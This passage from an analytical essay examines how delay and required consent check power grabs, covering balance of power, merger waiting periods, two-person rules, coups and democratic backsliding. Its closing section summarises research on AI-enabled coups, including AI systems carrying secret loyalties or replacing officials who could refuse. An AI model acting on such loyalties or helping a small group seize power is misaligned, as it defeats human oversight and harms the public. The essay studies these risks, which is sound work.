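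A shortage of time can't explain this, because Britain had the world's strongest navy for most of the nineteenth century, which gave other governments decades to organize against it. Levy and Thompson think states feared sea powers less because those powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' land. Navies are also poorly suited to occupying an inland capital. Rivals who don't feel threatened won't use the time they have, and a leading state that appears harmless as it grows may never face a coalition.

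Supporters of balance-of-power theory can answer many of its apparent failures with Levy's argument that expansionist states either lose to blocking coalitions or never try, because they expect such coalitions to form. Datasets of wars and alliances would miss most of the cases in which states never tried, so they probably understate how well balancing works. But the same argument makes the theory hard to disprove, since anyone can attribute a peaceful century to successful deterrence. It also can't explain Qin, which attacked repeatedly and won despite the coalitions against it.

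### Waiting for somebody else to act

A common reason states fail to balance is buck-passing, in which each state leaves others to resist the rising power. They all benefit if one of them stops it, but the state that does so spends money and loses lives. Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma.

In a hypothetical case, any one of several rivals could stop the rising state alone, and doing so would bring that rival half as much harm as living under the rising state's domination. If the rivals can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when the chance that all the others will wait is 50 percent. With two rivals, each therefore waits half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25 percent. With six, each waits 87 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 44 percent.

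Giving these rivals more time doesn't help if waiting does them no harm. A state that might be willing to act in the last possible year has no reason to act earlier, because another state may act first. Everyone then waits until the last year, and the chance that nobody acts is 44 percent whether the rivals have one year or a hundred. In reality, waiting makes the rising state harder to stop. That gives rivals a reason to hurry, but a weak one when the state grows in small steps, as Qin did. The students in the laboratory groups of four solved a similar problem by talking and making agreements, which suggests that rivals gain more from a way to coordinate than from a later deadline.

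The volunteer's dilemma treats each state as a single decision-maker, but many governments can't agree on what they are facing. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* calls the result underbalancing, in which a state fails to recognize a dangerous threat, chooses not to react to it, or reacts inadequately. The book explains underbalancing by four conditions inside a state: whether leaders agree about the threat and the remedy, whether the elite is united, whether society is united, and how easily the government could fall. Schweller applies this explanation to Britain and France between the world wars, to France from 1877 to 1913, and to the war of 1864–70 between Paraguay and three of its neighbors.

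France's response to Hitler fits the description well. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France had a caretaker government that faced an election in seven weeks. Its generals had no force ready for a small, quick operation and warned that expelling the Germans might require general mobilization. Hitler had been in power for three years by then, and another three and a half passed before France went to war. There is no obvious limit to how long a government this divided might take to decide, so a longer warning may accomplish little.

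Underbalancing is easier to identify in hindsight. Some historians defend British caution in 1938, arguing that the extra year let the air force acquire modern fighters and extend its radar chain. If they are right, a response that looked inadequate at the time was partly preparation for a better one.

### Seizing land before anyone can answer

Most of these cases concern states that rose over decades. The political scientist Dan Altman studies the other extreme, in which a state takes territory suddenly, by fait accompli. A state that makes a coercive threat demands the land and waits for an answer, which gives its opponent time to arm, look for allies or refuse. If time to react protects states, faits accomplis should succeed more often than threats.

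Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, compiled data on every such land grab since 1918 and found that states gained territory this way far more often than by forcing another state to hand it over. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers conquest more broadly, using data on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, states that attempted conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, large conquests have become rarer but small seizures have persisted, and states attempting conquest have more often tried to avoid a war.

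The comparison with coercive threats supports the claim about time, but it may exaggerate the difference because successful threats are harder to detect than invasions. A government that gives up an island after a private threat may describe the transfer as a friendly settlement, and a threat that worked without being spoken would leave no trace.

The small size of the territory seized could also explain why faits accomplis work. According to a critique on the defense website War on the Rocks, most of the postwar cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. Even with months to decide, a government may let such a place go because it isn't worth a war. Altman also found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted what he calls gray areas, either islands awkwardly placed between two countries or stretches where the border was ambiguous. Seizures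 there were more likely to gain territory without provoking war. The victim and its allies first have to settle whether anyone has broken a rule, which slows their reaction however fast the troops moved.

A quick seizure of territory can also be a large one, as several well-known cases show. In August 1990, Iraq overran all of Kuwait in about two days. An American-led coalition spent more than five months assembling half a million troops in the region and drove the Iraqis out by the end of February 1991. Argentina took the Falkland Islands, with a population of about 1,800, in a single day in April 1982, and Britain recaptured them ten weeks later. In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea, which had more than two million people, less than three weeks after its soldiers seized the parliament there. Ukraine did not fight to keep it at the time.

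All three seizures were fast, and two of them failed. Speed let the attacker take the land, but keeping it depended on whether anyone was able and willing to fight for it. The coalition in Kuwait still needed time to build up its forces through Saudi ports and airfields, which Iraq left alone for five months. If Iraqi troops had pushed on into Saudi Arabia in August, reversing the conquest would have been much harder.

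Even when two armies have similar abilities, terrain can make a brief head start almost irreversible. The line dividing Kashmir between India and Pakistan stopped short of the Siachen Glacier, which left its ownership unclear. In April 1984, India flew troops to the passes above the glacier shortly before a Pakistani force could occupy them. India has held the high ground ever since, because attacking uphill at 6,000 meters is extremely hard.

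In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argued that countries worried about faits accomplis should concentrate on deterring and reversing them rather than on defending every exposed place. A credible threat to resist an all-out attack won't necessarily deter a small seizure, a problem NATO also faced in West Germany. He thought the best remedy was often a tripwire, a small force that an attacker would have to fight or capture. The American, British and French troops in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on them would have immediately involved three nuclear powers. Altman warned, however, that allied troops may not be enough to deter an attacker, that American ones may not be worth the risk, and that sending them can itself be a provocation.

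## Waiting periods in legislation, takeovers and mergers

Governments have few ways to make a rival state wait, because no court has authority over both. Within a country, lawmakers can impose a waiting period and judges can enforce it. When lawmakers later change or abolish the waiting period, the result is close to an experiment, because the same kinds of people pursue the same aims while others have more or less time to respond.

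### Second chambers, vetoes and repeated readings

*The Federalist* contains an early case for delay in lawmaking. In No. 63, Madison argued that a public gripped by a passing passion may demand measures it will soon regret, and that a senate can hold them off "until reason, justice, and truth can regain their authority over the public mind". He thought such a body might have spared Athens the shame of sentencing citizens to drink hemlock one day and voting them statues the next. His argument in No. 62 that a Senate would protect the public is about consent, because usurpers would need the agreement of "two distinct bodies" instead of one. That protection would work equally well if both chambers voted on the same afternoon.

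Hamilton defended the president's veto on similar grounds in Federalist No. 73. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Hamilton admitted that the veto would block some good laws but thought that stopping bad ones would more than make up for the loss.

Hamilton wanted lawmaking to be slow but the executive to be quick. In Federalist No. 70, he praised the "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" of a single president, which a country needs when an enemy attacks. The two positions are consistent if legislatures mostly make the first move and presidents mostly respond to others' moves. Slow lawmaking lengthens the time a bad law takes to lock in, and a quick executive shortens the time the country takes to react in a war. But a president can also make the first move, and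 then the same speed leaves everyone else less time to react. Hamilton answered that the public can watch one person more easily than a council whose members blame each other.

American checks combine delay with a power to refuse, so we can't tell from their record how much the delay contributes. Britain separated the two. Until 1911, the House of Lords could block most bills for good. The Parliament Act of that year let the elected House of Commons overrule the Lords after about two years, and a second act in 1949 cut the delay to about one. Between 1911 and 2004, only seven bills became law over the Lords' objection. Perhaps delay alone is a strong check, and governments usually preferred compromise to waiting. Or perhaps the unelected Lords rarely dared to use the delay. The delay also matters more near an election. A government in its last year has no time to wait, so a one-year delay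 is almost a veto, but a newly elected government can start early.

The Irish Home Rule bill was one of the first tests of the Parliament Act 1911. The government introduced the bill in April 1912, and it was clear that the Lords could delay it until 1914. Unionists in Ulster used the time to organize a militia and smuggle in about 25,000 rifles. The bill became law in September 1914, but Parliament suspended it the same day because of the First World War, and it never took effect. The delay gave the unionist minority time to resist, but they did so mainly by preparing for civil war.

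Legislatures can usually waive their own delays. President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, three days after its introduction in October 2001. Congress had set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A longer debate in 2001 might have changed little, or powers may be harder to remove once agencies are using them. Comparing hurried laws with ordinary ones doesn't show which explanation is right, because legislators hurry in emergencies, when they would probably pass different laws anyway.

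A waiting period also achieves little if nobody can see the text that will be voted on. The Illinois constitution requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days. Legislators get around this by taking a bill that has already had most of its readings and replacing its entire text. California's voters closed a similar loophole in 2016 by requiring the final text of a bill to be online for 72 hours before the last vote.

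### Takeover bids

A bidder can bypass managers who oppose a takeover by making a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. Before 1968, American law left cash offers almost unregulated. A bidder could announce one without warning, keep it open for a few days and buy shares in the order they arrived. Shareholders who held out for a better price risked missing the offer, so each had a reason to sell quickly even if they would all have done better by waiting. The students in Calford and Oprea's market-entry game rushed for much the same reason.

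The Williams Act of 1968 made bidders disclose who they were, where their money came from and what they intended. *Cash Tender Offers* (1967), a law journal article written while Congress was considering the legislation, quotes a clause requiring buyers who sought control to reveal any plans to liquidate the company, sell its assets or merge it. Disclosing plans addresses a weakness Hamilton conceded in his argument about armies, that people may watch a build-up without knowing its purpose. The act also let shareholders withdraw their shares from an offer during its first week. Bidders who wanted only some of the shares had to buy proportionally from everyone who responded in the first ten days, so shareholders had much less reason to rush.

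In 1979, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted rules that lengthened the minimum offer period, requiring tender offers to stay open for at least 20 business days. By then, 37 states had takeover laws of their own, according to *The Effect of the New SEC Rules on the Constitutionality of State Takeover Statutes*.

Jarrell and Bradley (1980), in *The Economic Effects of Federal and State Regulations of Cash Tender Offers*, found that the average premium bidders paid over the market price was about 32 percent before the Williams Act, about 53 percent after it, and about 73 percent where a state law also applied. First bidders probably had to offer more because disclosure and delay let rivals study the target using information the first bidder had paid to find, and let managers look for a friendlier buyer.

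Shareholders who received an offer apparently did better, but higher prices discourage bids. Suppose four possible takeovers would raise their targets' values by 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and bidders pay half the gain as a premium. The average premium is 25 percent. If delay makes the two smaller deals too expensive, the average rises to 35 percent, even though no shareholder gets a better price and the shareholders of two companies lose a premium. Critics add that managers who don't fear a takeover have less reason to run a company well. A 1992 Cato Institute article dismissed the Williams Act as "disclosure and delay" rules and treated repeal as the free-market ideal.

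The Williams Act may also have contributed less to the rise in premiums than the averages suggest. Kevin Nathan and Terrence O'Keefe found in 1989 that most of the rise came after 1972, and that premiums rose in negotiated mergers as well as in tender offers. Jarrell and Bradley's figures also predate the 20-day minimum, so they can't measure the effect of those extra days.

Extra time doesn't help everyone equally. An Illinois law required bidders to give notice 20 business days before a takeover offer could begin. During that time, the target's managers could campaign against the bid, but the bidder could not present its offer to shareholders. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982, partly because it obstructed offers nationwide.

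In April 2026, SEC staff cut the minimum period for some tender offers from 20 business days to 10, citing technological advances among their reasons. An offer for another company qualifies only if the target's board has agreed to the deal, the bidder offers a fixed cash price for all the shares, and the target publishes its response by the end of the next business day. If a rival makes a tender offer, the first offer must stay open for 20 business days.

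Shareholders can probably read an offer faster than they could in 1979. But a rival bidder still has to value the company and arrange financing, and must now announce its own offer within ten business days to restore the other ten days. Companies often announce an agreed deal before the offer opens, which gives rivals a little more time. Because the order shortens the delay without reducing disclosure, a later fall in competing bids would be better evidence of delay's effect than the comparison of bids before and after 1968.

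### Reporting a merger before it closes

Competitors that agree to merge may want to finish before the government notices. Congress restricted such mergers in 1914. According to *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022), companies responded by buying competitors' assets instead of their shares, and after Congress closed that loophole in 1950, they merged quietly. By the time officials discovered one of these "midnight mergers", the companies had shared information and combined their assets, which made them very hard to separate. El Paso Natural Gas, for example, acquired a competing pipeline company in 1957. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered it to give the company up, but the separation took until 1974.

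The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them. The buyer and seller file data about the deal, their industry and their own businesses, then wait, usually for 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. An agency that wants more information can issue a Second Request, which keeps the deal on hold until the companies have supplied it and, usually, another 30 days have passed. The companies may then merge unless the agency has gone to court.

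The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 2,006 reported deals. The agencies issued 41 Second Requests and took action against 18 mergers, two of which the companies had not reported. In one case, the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought a developer of a new heart valve and, 24 hours later, agreed to buy that developer's closest competitor. A court blocked the second purchase.

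Reportable deals make up about 15 to 20 percent of all American deals, according to an FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Yet 16 of the 18 actions concerned them. This may be because large deals do more harm, or because the agencies mostly act on what companies are required to tell them.

### The exemption of 2001

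*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses a change in the law to separate those explanations. A 2001 amendment raised the reporting threshold for deals from about $10–15 million to $50 million but did not change which mergers were legal. Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, since a recession or a stock market boom should have affected both. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with other mergers.

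The table gives yearly averages from the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018).

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| Newly exempt mergers of all kinds | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

The total number of newly exempt mergers fell, as it did for larger deals. But Wollmann estimates that mergers between companies in the same industry rose by about 324 a year relative to the rest. When he left out deals above $150 million to make the two groups more alike, the relative increase was still about a fifth. He concludes that companies had been avoiding mergers they expected the government to stop, and began attempting them when it was no longer likely to find out.

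Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study had not shown harm to competition. The number of blocked mergers doesn't show such harm, since it fell roughly in line with the number of mergers. But this is a weak test, because the agencies more often make companies restructure a deal than abandon it, and the figures leave out deals that companies don't dare to propose.

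Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis is a better answer. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose a clinic nearby, and a merger of two small clinics can leave a town with one provider. *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. The FTC forced the sale of clinics in nearly 90 percent of the reported acquisitions that would have made a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions, even when they created a monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and hospitalization rates rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

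Wollmann estimates, using a model of the industry, that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion for $10 million in extra agency costs. The benefit estimate depends on the model and on the dollar value he gives to a year of life, but the contrast in enforcement does not. That contrast is hard to explain unless the agencies were missing mergers they would have challenged.

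Investors may have expected less competition too. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that acquirers and their competitors had higher abnormal share returns after unreported acquisitions than after other mergers. Competitors would gain from a merger that let the whole industry raise prices. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries more and less exposed to the 2001 change and also finds a shift toward same-industry mergers and repeat buyers. But it finds a shift toward larger deals as well, which an exemption for small deals doesn't obviously explain.

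### Notice without a waiting period

The 2001 amendment removed both the duty to report and the duty to wait, so Wollmann's results can't show which had been restraining companies. Barrios and Wollmann found a rule that requires notice but no waiting period. Under securities law, a publicly traded company that makes an acquisition worth at least 10 percent of its own assets must publish a report promptly after the deal closes. The report informs officials and competitors of the merger, but only after it has happened.

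Barrios and Wollmann compared acquisitions just above and just below the 10 percent threshold from 2002 to 2016, leaving out those that companies had to report in advance. Just above the threshold, the share of deals with a published report rose by 34 percent and the share of same-industry mergers fell by 11 percent. Among deals the government already knew about, the share of same-industry mergers did not drop at the threshold. Publicity therefore seems to deter some companies even without a waiting period, presumably because the government can still sue after a merger closes, though it rarely does.

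Companies also seem to value secrecy. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that after 2001, deals with undisclosed prices became nearly 50 percent more common relative to deals with disclosed prices. Lawyers warn clients that even a press release can alert the authorities to an exempt merger.

Changes that affected delay alone are harder to find. From February 2021 to February 2025, the agencies did not let companies close early when a deal looked harmless, so more of them had to wait the full 30 days. But these were mostly deals that nobody wanted to stop, so the longer waits are weak evidence of how delay affects harmful ones. Delay clearly mattered in the era of midnight mergers, when judges often refused to break up companies that had already combined. It is reasonable to conclude that notice deters companies as long as somebody can still act on it, and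 that waiting periods matter most where a deal would be hard to undo.

### Thirty days against a faster company

A fixed waiting period gives the agencies the same number of days however many deals companies report. In fiscal year 2021, companies reported 3,520 deals, more than twice as many as the year before. According to the FTC, the share that received a Second Request fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent, and then to 1.6 percent in 2022. The additional deals may have been unusually harmless, but it is also possible that staff ran out of time to examine them. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, argued that Congress had chosen the 30-day period when filings were fewer and simpler. A bill introduced in 2022 would have extended the wait to 120 days, but Congress did not pass it.

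The agencies also gain time when companies are slow to respond. Suppose two companies need 120 days to answer a Second Request. The government has 30 days before it issues the request, 120 while the companies gather documents and 30 afterward, or 180 in all. If AI lets the companies answer ten times faster, the total falls to 72 days without any change in the law. An agency that needs 150 days to prepare a lawsuit would then miss the deadline it used to meet, unless it had become faster too.

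Officials can bargain for more time. *US DOJ offers phased second-request review in exchange for timing agreement* (Fortes and May, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department offered to narrow its information requests for companies that agree to wait 60 days after complying, instead of the statutory 30. Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* notes that the department had asked for 90 days in its previous model agreement. Companies don't have to accept, and one that could answer a full request in a few days would have little reason to.

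Sometimes a fixed period helps the faster side. The Williams Act gave investors who had bought more than 5 percent of a company ten days to disclose it, and they could keep buying during that time. In 2010, two investors revealed that they had together acquired more than a quarter of the retailer J. C. Penney. The SEC shortened the deadline to five business days in 2024. If people can buy shares faster, the deadline has to be shorter to give others the same warning.

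More informative filings could save officials time even if the wait stayed the same. In February 2025, the FTC introduced a longer merger form, which it expected to add an average of 68 hours to preparing each filing. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, partly because the agency had not identified any illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The old form returned in March 2026. According to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026), an appeals court then paused the case until the end of the year so that the agencies could consider new rules.

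Companies have found ways to combine without a merger they must report. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology but doesn't buy the company. Microsoft did this with the AI company Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. The FTC (2026) and the Justice Department say they are concerned that companies may structure some of these deals to avoid reporting them.

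## Two-person rules, coups and gradual seizures of power

If officials do nothing during a merger waiting period, the companies may combine when it ends. Under a two-person rule, an act can't go ahead until a second person agrees, so that person can block it by doing nothing. A company that works faster can get more done during a fixed wait, but speed doesn't remove the need for a second person's agreement.

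### Two keys and two signatures

The best-known two-person rules protect nuclear weapons. The rule in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or a critical part of one. The Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must have a certificate of reliability, know the task's safety and security requirements, and be able to spot a wrong step promptly, so a guard who happens to be in the room doesn't count. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* similarly states that no lone individual should have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

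According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, launching from an American missile silo requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval. The missiles have to be ready to launch within minutes, so the Air Force probably had to rely for protection on the chance that one officer would refuse, rather than on delay.

Two-person rules protect only against unauthorized acts. The U.S. Department of Defense describes the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, so no one else has to agree to the decision. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

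Companies use the same principle for payments. One employee enters the amount and the recipient, and another has to approve them before the bank sends the money, so entering a payment faster doesn't help a dishonest employee steal.

### Locks that only delay

A time lock protects a bank vault by delay alone. American banks began using these locks in the 1870s, when robbers were kidnapping cashiers to get the combination. If the staff set the lock for nine the next morning, nobody can open the vault earlier, so threatening the manager is useless. A second keyholder would have protected the vault less well, since a gang can take two families hostage as easily as one. The lock no longer stops robbers after nine, so the delay protects the money only because other people are around by then, and one of them has probably noticed that the cashier is missing.

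A delay only helps if someone uses it. Token holders in the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk voted on changes to its software, and a two-thirds majority could carry out an emergency proposal after one day. In April 2022, an attacker posted a public proposal that would hand over the project's funds, and nobody used the one-day delay to stop it. The attacker then borrowed enough to control two-thirds of the votes for a few seconds and approved the proposal. The project lost about $180 million.

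### How second checks fail

Two people are much safer than one only if they judge independently. Suppose one officer in a thousand would misuse a weapon. If partners are assigned at random, only one pair in a million will consist of two such officers. But if the second officer approves nine requests in ten without looking, the rule will stop only one in ten attempts by a dishonest first officer.

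Routine is probably the most common reason for such approvals. In August 2007, an American crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked whether the warheads were real, but about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed that they were. In August 2020, three people at Citibank and its contractor approved a payment that was supposed to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. All three had misunderstood the same boxes on the screen, so the two extra approvals didn't catch the mistake.

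Deference can have the same result. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to do so before an observer stopped them. Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not comply. A second person evidently needs to know enough to object and to have someone who can confirm the objection.

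Collusion is harder to study because successful colluders stay hidden. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at a Montana missile base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating without reporting it. These officers were supposed to check each other underground. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has repeatedly found that frauds involving several people cost employers more than frauds by one person, though this may be because larger schemes need more people.

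Speed can also weaken consent indirectly. Someone who approves 100 payments in an eight-hour day has almost five minutes for each. If AI starts preparing 1,000 a day, the same person has about 29 seconds for each, and the approval may become a formality. Meaningful consent therefore requires enough time to understand the request, though it doesn't depend on delay as a separate protection.

### Coups as guesses about other soldiers

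A coup needs the cooperation of far more people than a two-person rule does. Thousands of soldiers must help or at least stay in barracks, and what each of them decides depends on what they expect the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this in *Seizing Power*, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

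Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each individual "has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. An officer mainly wants to know who will win, because ending up on the losing side can mean prison or death. People often picture a coup instead as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins.

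Suppose an officer loses 10 points for being on the defeated side and 4 points for helping the plotters, because the officer prefers the government. If the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the officer loses 10(1 − *p*) + 4 points on average by joining and 10*p* by resisting, and so joins once *p* is above 0.7. An army whose officers all prefer the government might therefore go along with a coup if each expects the others to support it.

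Plotters often head for the radio station because they need to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded and that resistance is minor, which Singh calls "making a fact". Coups usually kill few people because commanders don't want to sacrifice soldiers for a lost cause. Rank also helps plotters persuade the army. Generals can make a coup look like an order from the top, and their attempts succeed more often than those of junior officers.

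On this account, speed matters in a coup because each side is racing to shape expectations. Plotters who control the news for a few hours may win before loyal officers learn how many others are loyal.

The reviewer Sutton considers the data highly credible whether or not one accepts the theory. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* is more critical. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages, but loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested them, which suggests that loyalty can outweigh messaging. The review also cites Turkey in 2016, where soldiers seized the state broadcaster and the coup still failed. That objection is weaker than it looks because the plotters never controlled the news. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public by video call when a presenter on a private channel held her phone up to the camera.

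### Seoul and Bangkok

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law for the first time in the country since 1980, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks, according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. Legislators could therefore force him to lift it, but only if at least 151 of the 300 got into the building. The times below come from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* and The Korea Times (2024). Other accounts put the declaration a few minutes later. Central Maine's *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024), for example, gives 10:29 p.m.

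| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls an emergency session |
| 11:00 p.m. | Martial law takes effect |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the Assembly's main building; staff block the hallways with furniture |
| 1:02 a.m. | 190 legislators, some of whom have climbed the fence, vote unanimously to end martial law |
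| By about 2:00 a.m. | Soldiers start to withdraw |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will accept the vote |

The legislators voted 38 minutes after the soldiers broke in. They might not have been able to if every officer had obeyed promptly. Kim Moon-sang, a colonel in the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul, later testified that he had refused three requests to let special forces helicopters in because nobody would explain their purpose. His refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not done so. Yoon disputed this account.

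The Assembly voted in time partly because officers withheld their consent. The vote made it clear to all the soldiers at the same time that obeying Yoon further would be illegal and that others would probably stop obeying him. They began leaving more than two hours before Yoon gave in, although the vote hadn't physically forced any of them out.

Thailand's coup of September 19, 2006, took about as long and succeeded. The army commander, Sonthi Boonyaratglin, sent tanks into Bangkok while the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, was in New York. Thaksin called a television station after ten in the evening to declare a state of emergency, but the broadcast went off the air before he finished. Around eleven, the generals announced that they had taken power. Nobody fired a shot, and the king endorsed the new rulers within a day or so.

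Thai legislators had no quick vote that could have ended the coup, and the army's own commander was leading it. Expectations differed too. Thailand has had around twenty coups since 1932, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, and armies that have staged one coup are more likely to try another. A Thai colonel therefore had good reason to think the other colonels would go along. Two cases can't prove much, but the time available was similar in both, so a lack of time can't be the whole reason Thaksin fell.

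A quick coup can also fail after it seems to have succeeded. In March 1920, a rebel naval brigade occupied Berlin in a single morning and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and called for a general strike. Workers shut down the city, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He resigned after four days.

### Takeovers without a decisive night

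Kapp's coup gave clerks in Berlin an obvious moment to refuse, but an elected leader who takes control slowly may never give them one. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that open coups and blatant election fraud had become less common, while there was more "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, usually by legal means. Bermeo noted that gradual backsliding often lacks an event dramatic enough to provoke resistance.

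Each step in a gradual seizure of power may be too small to be worth resisting on its own. Suppose protesting does each participant 8 units of harm and each new restriction does them 5. Nobody protests, though ten such restrictions do 50 units of harm. People would protest the first restriction if they knew nine more were coming, but they can't tell whether a new media law is the start of a series or an isolated bad law. States make a similar mistake when they do too little to balance against a rival that grows in small steps.

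During a gradual seizure of power, the people whose consent is needed also become less independent. When a ruling party appoints the judges who review its laws, the same group controls both the laws and their review. After winning power in 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party refused to recognize judges whom the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal and put loyalists in their place. A law of January 2016 then let a minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the tribunal and a president allied with the party kept obstructing the next government's reforms after the party lost the 2023 election.

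The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores countries' political systems using the judgments of thousands of experts, has counted how often such declines stop. Between 1900 and 2023, it found 99 episodes in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. About 80 percent ended in breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy. From 1994 on, 41 of the 49 episodes with a known outcome ended in breakdown, but 54 percent of the recent breakdowns were followed by a "U-turn", in which democracy returned.

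*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, with 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025. Of these, 28 had been democracies at the start, and 15 of the 28 had already broken down. That is only 54 percent, but most of the other 13 had entered the count within the previous two years, so some may still break down.

About half of coups fail, while most of these declines end in breakdown, the opposite of what we would expect if slowness protected people. The comparison is imperfect because coups often target dictators and V-Dem's episodes include some coups. V-Dem also counts an episode only after a country's score has fallen substantially, so attempts that opponents stop early never enter the data. Kaufman (2025) points to a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of collapse. Some political scientists also doubt the expert scores,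 since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less decline. Even so, there is no sign in the data that slow takeovers are easier to stop.

Acting early does seem to help. In successful recoveries, the decline in democracy stopped after an average of four years and reversed within six, about the length of one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. V-Dem concludes that opponents must act quickly, which fits the idea of a lock-in time, here perhaps five to ten years. But the pattern would look much the same if weak autocrats fell early whatever their opponents did, leaving the strong ones in power after a decade.

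Recoveries may also be less solid than they appear. Nord counts 102 U-turns among 198 episodes of decline in all kinds of regimes between 1900 and 2023. Bianchi and colleagues object that more than half of U-turns began and ended in countries that weren't democracies. About 82 percent of the U-turns that restored democracy before 1994 lasted at least five years. Only two since then have lasted that long, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

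Backsliding can also be fast. Nord and colleagues report that American democracy declined as far in 2025 as countries in the current wave typically have in about a decade. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, five after military coups and one after a president's seizure of power in Tunisia. The quality of American elections had barely changed, so voters could still check the government at scheduled elections.

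### Coups with fewer people to persuade

Kapp failed because he needed the cooperation of bank clerks and railway workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) begins by asking Davidson how people stage coups without AI. AI could remove a constraint on past plotters, who had to win over or neutralize people who could refuse to help.

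"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace officials and troops with AI systems that obey only the leadership. Someone at an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that remains after a government or army adopts them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

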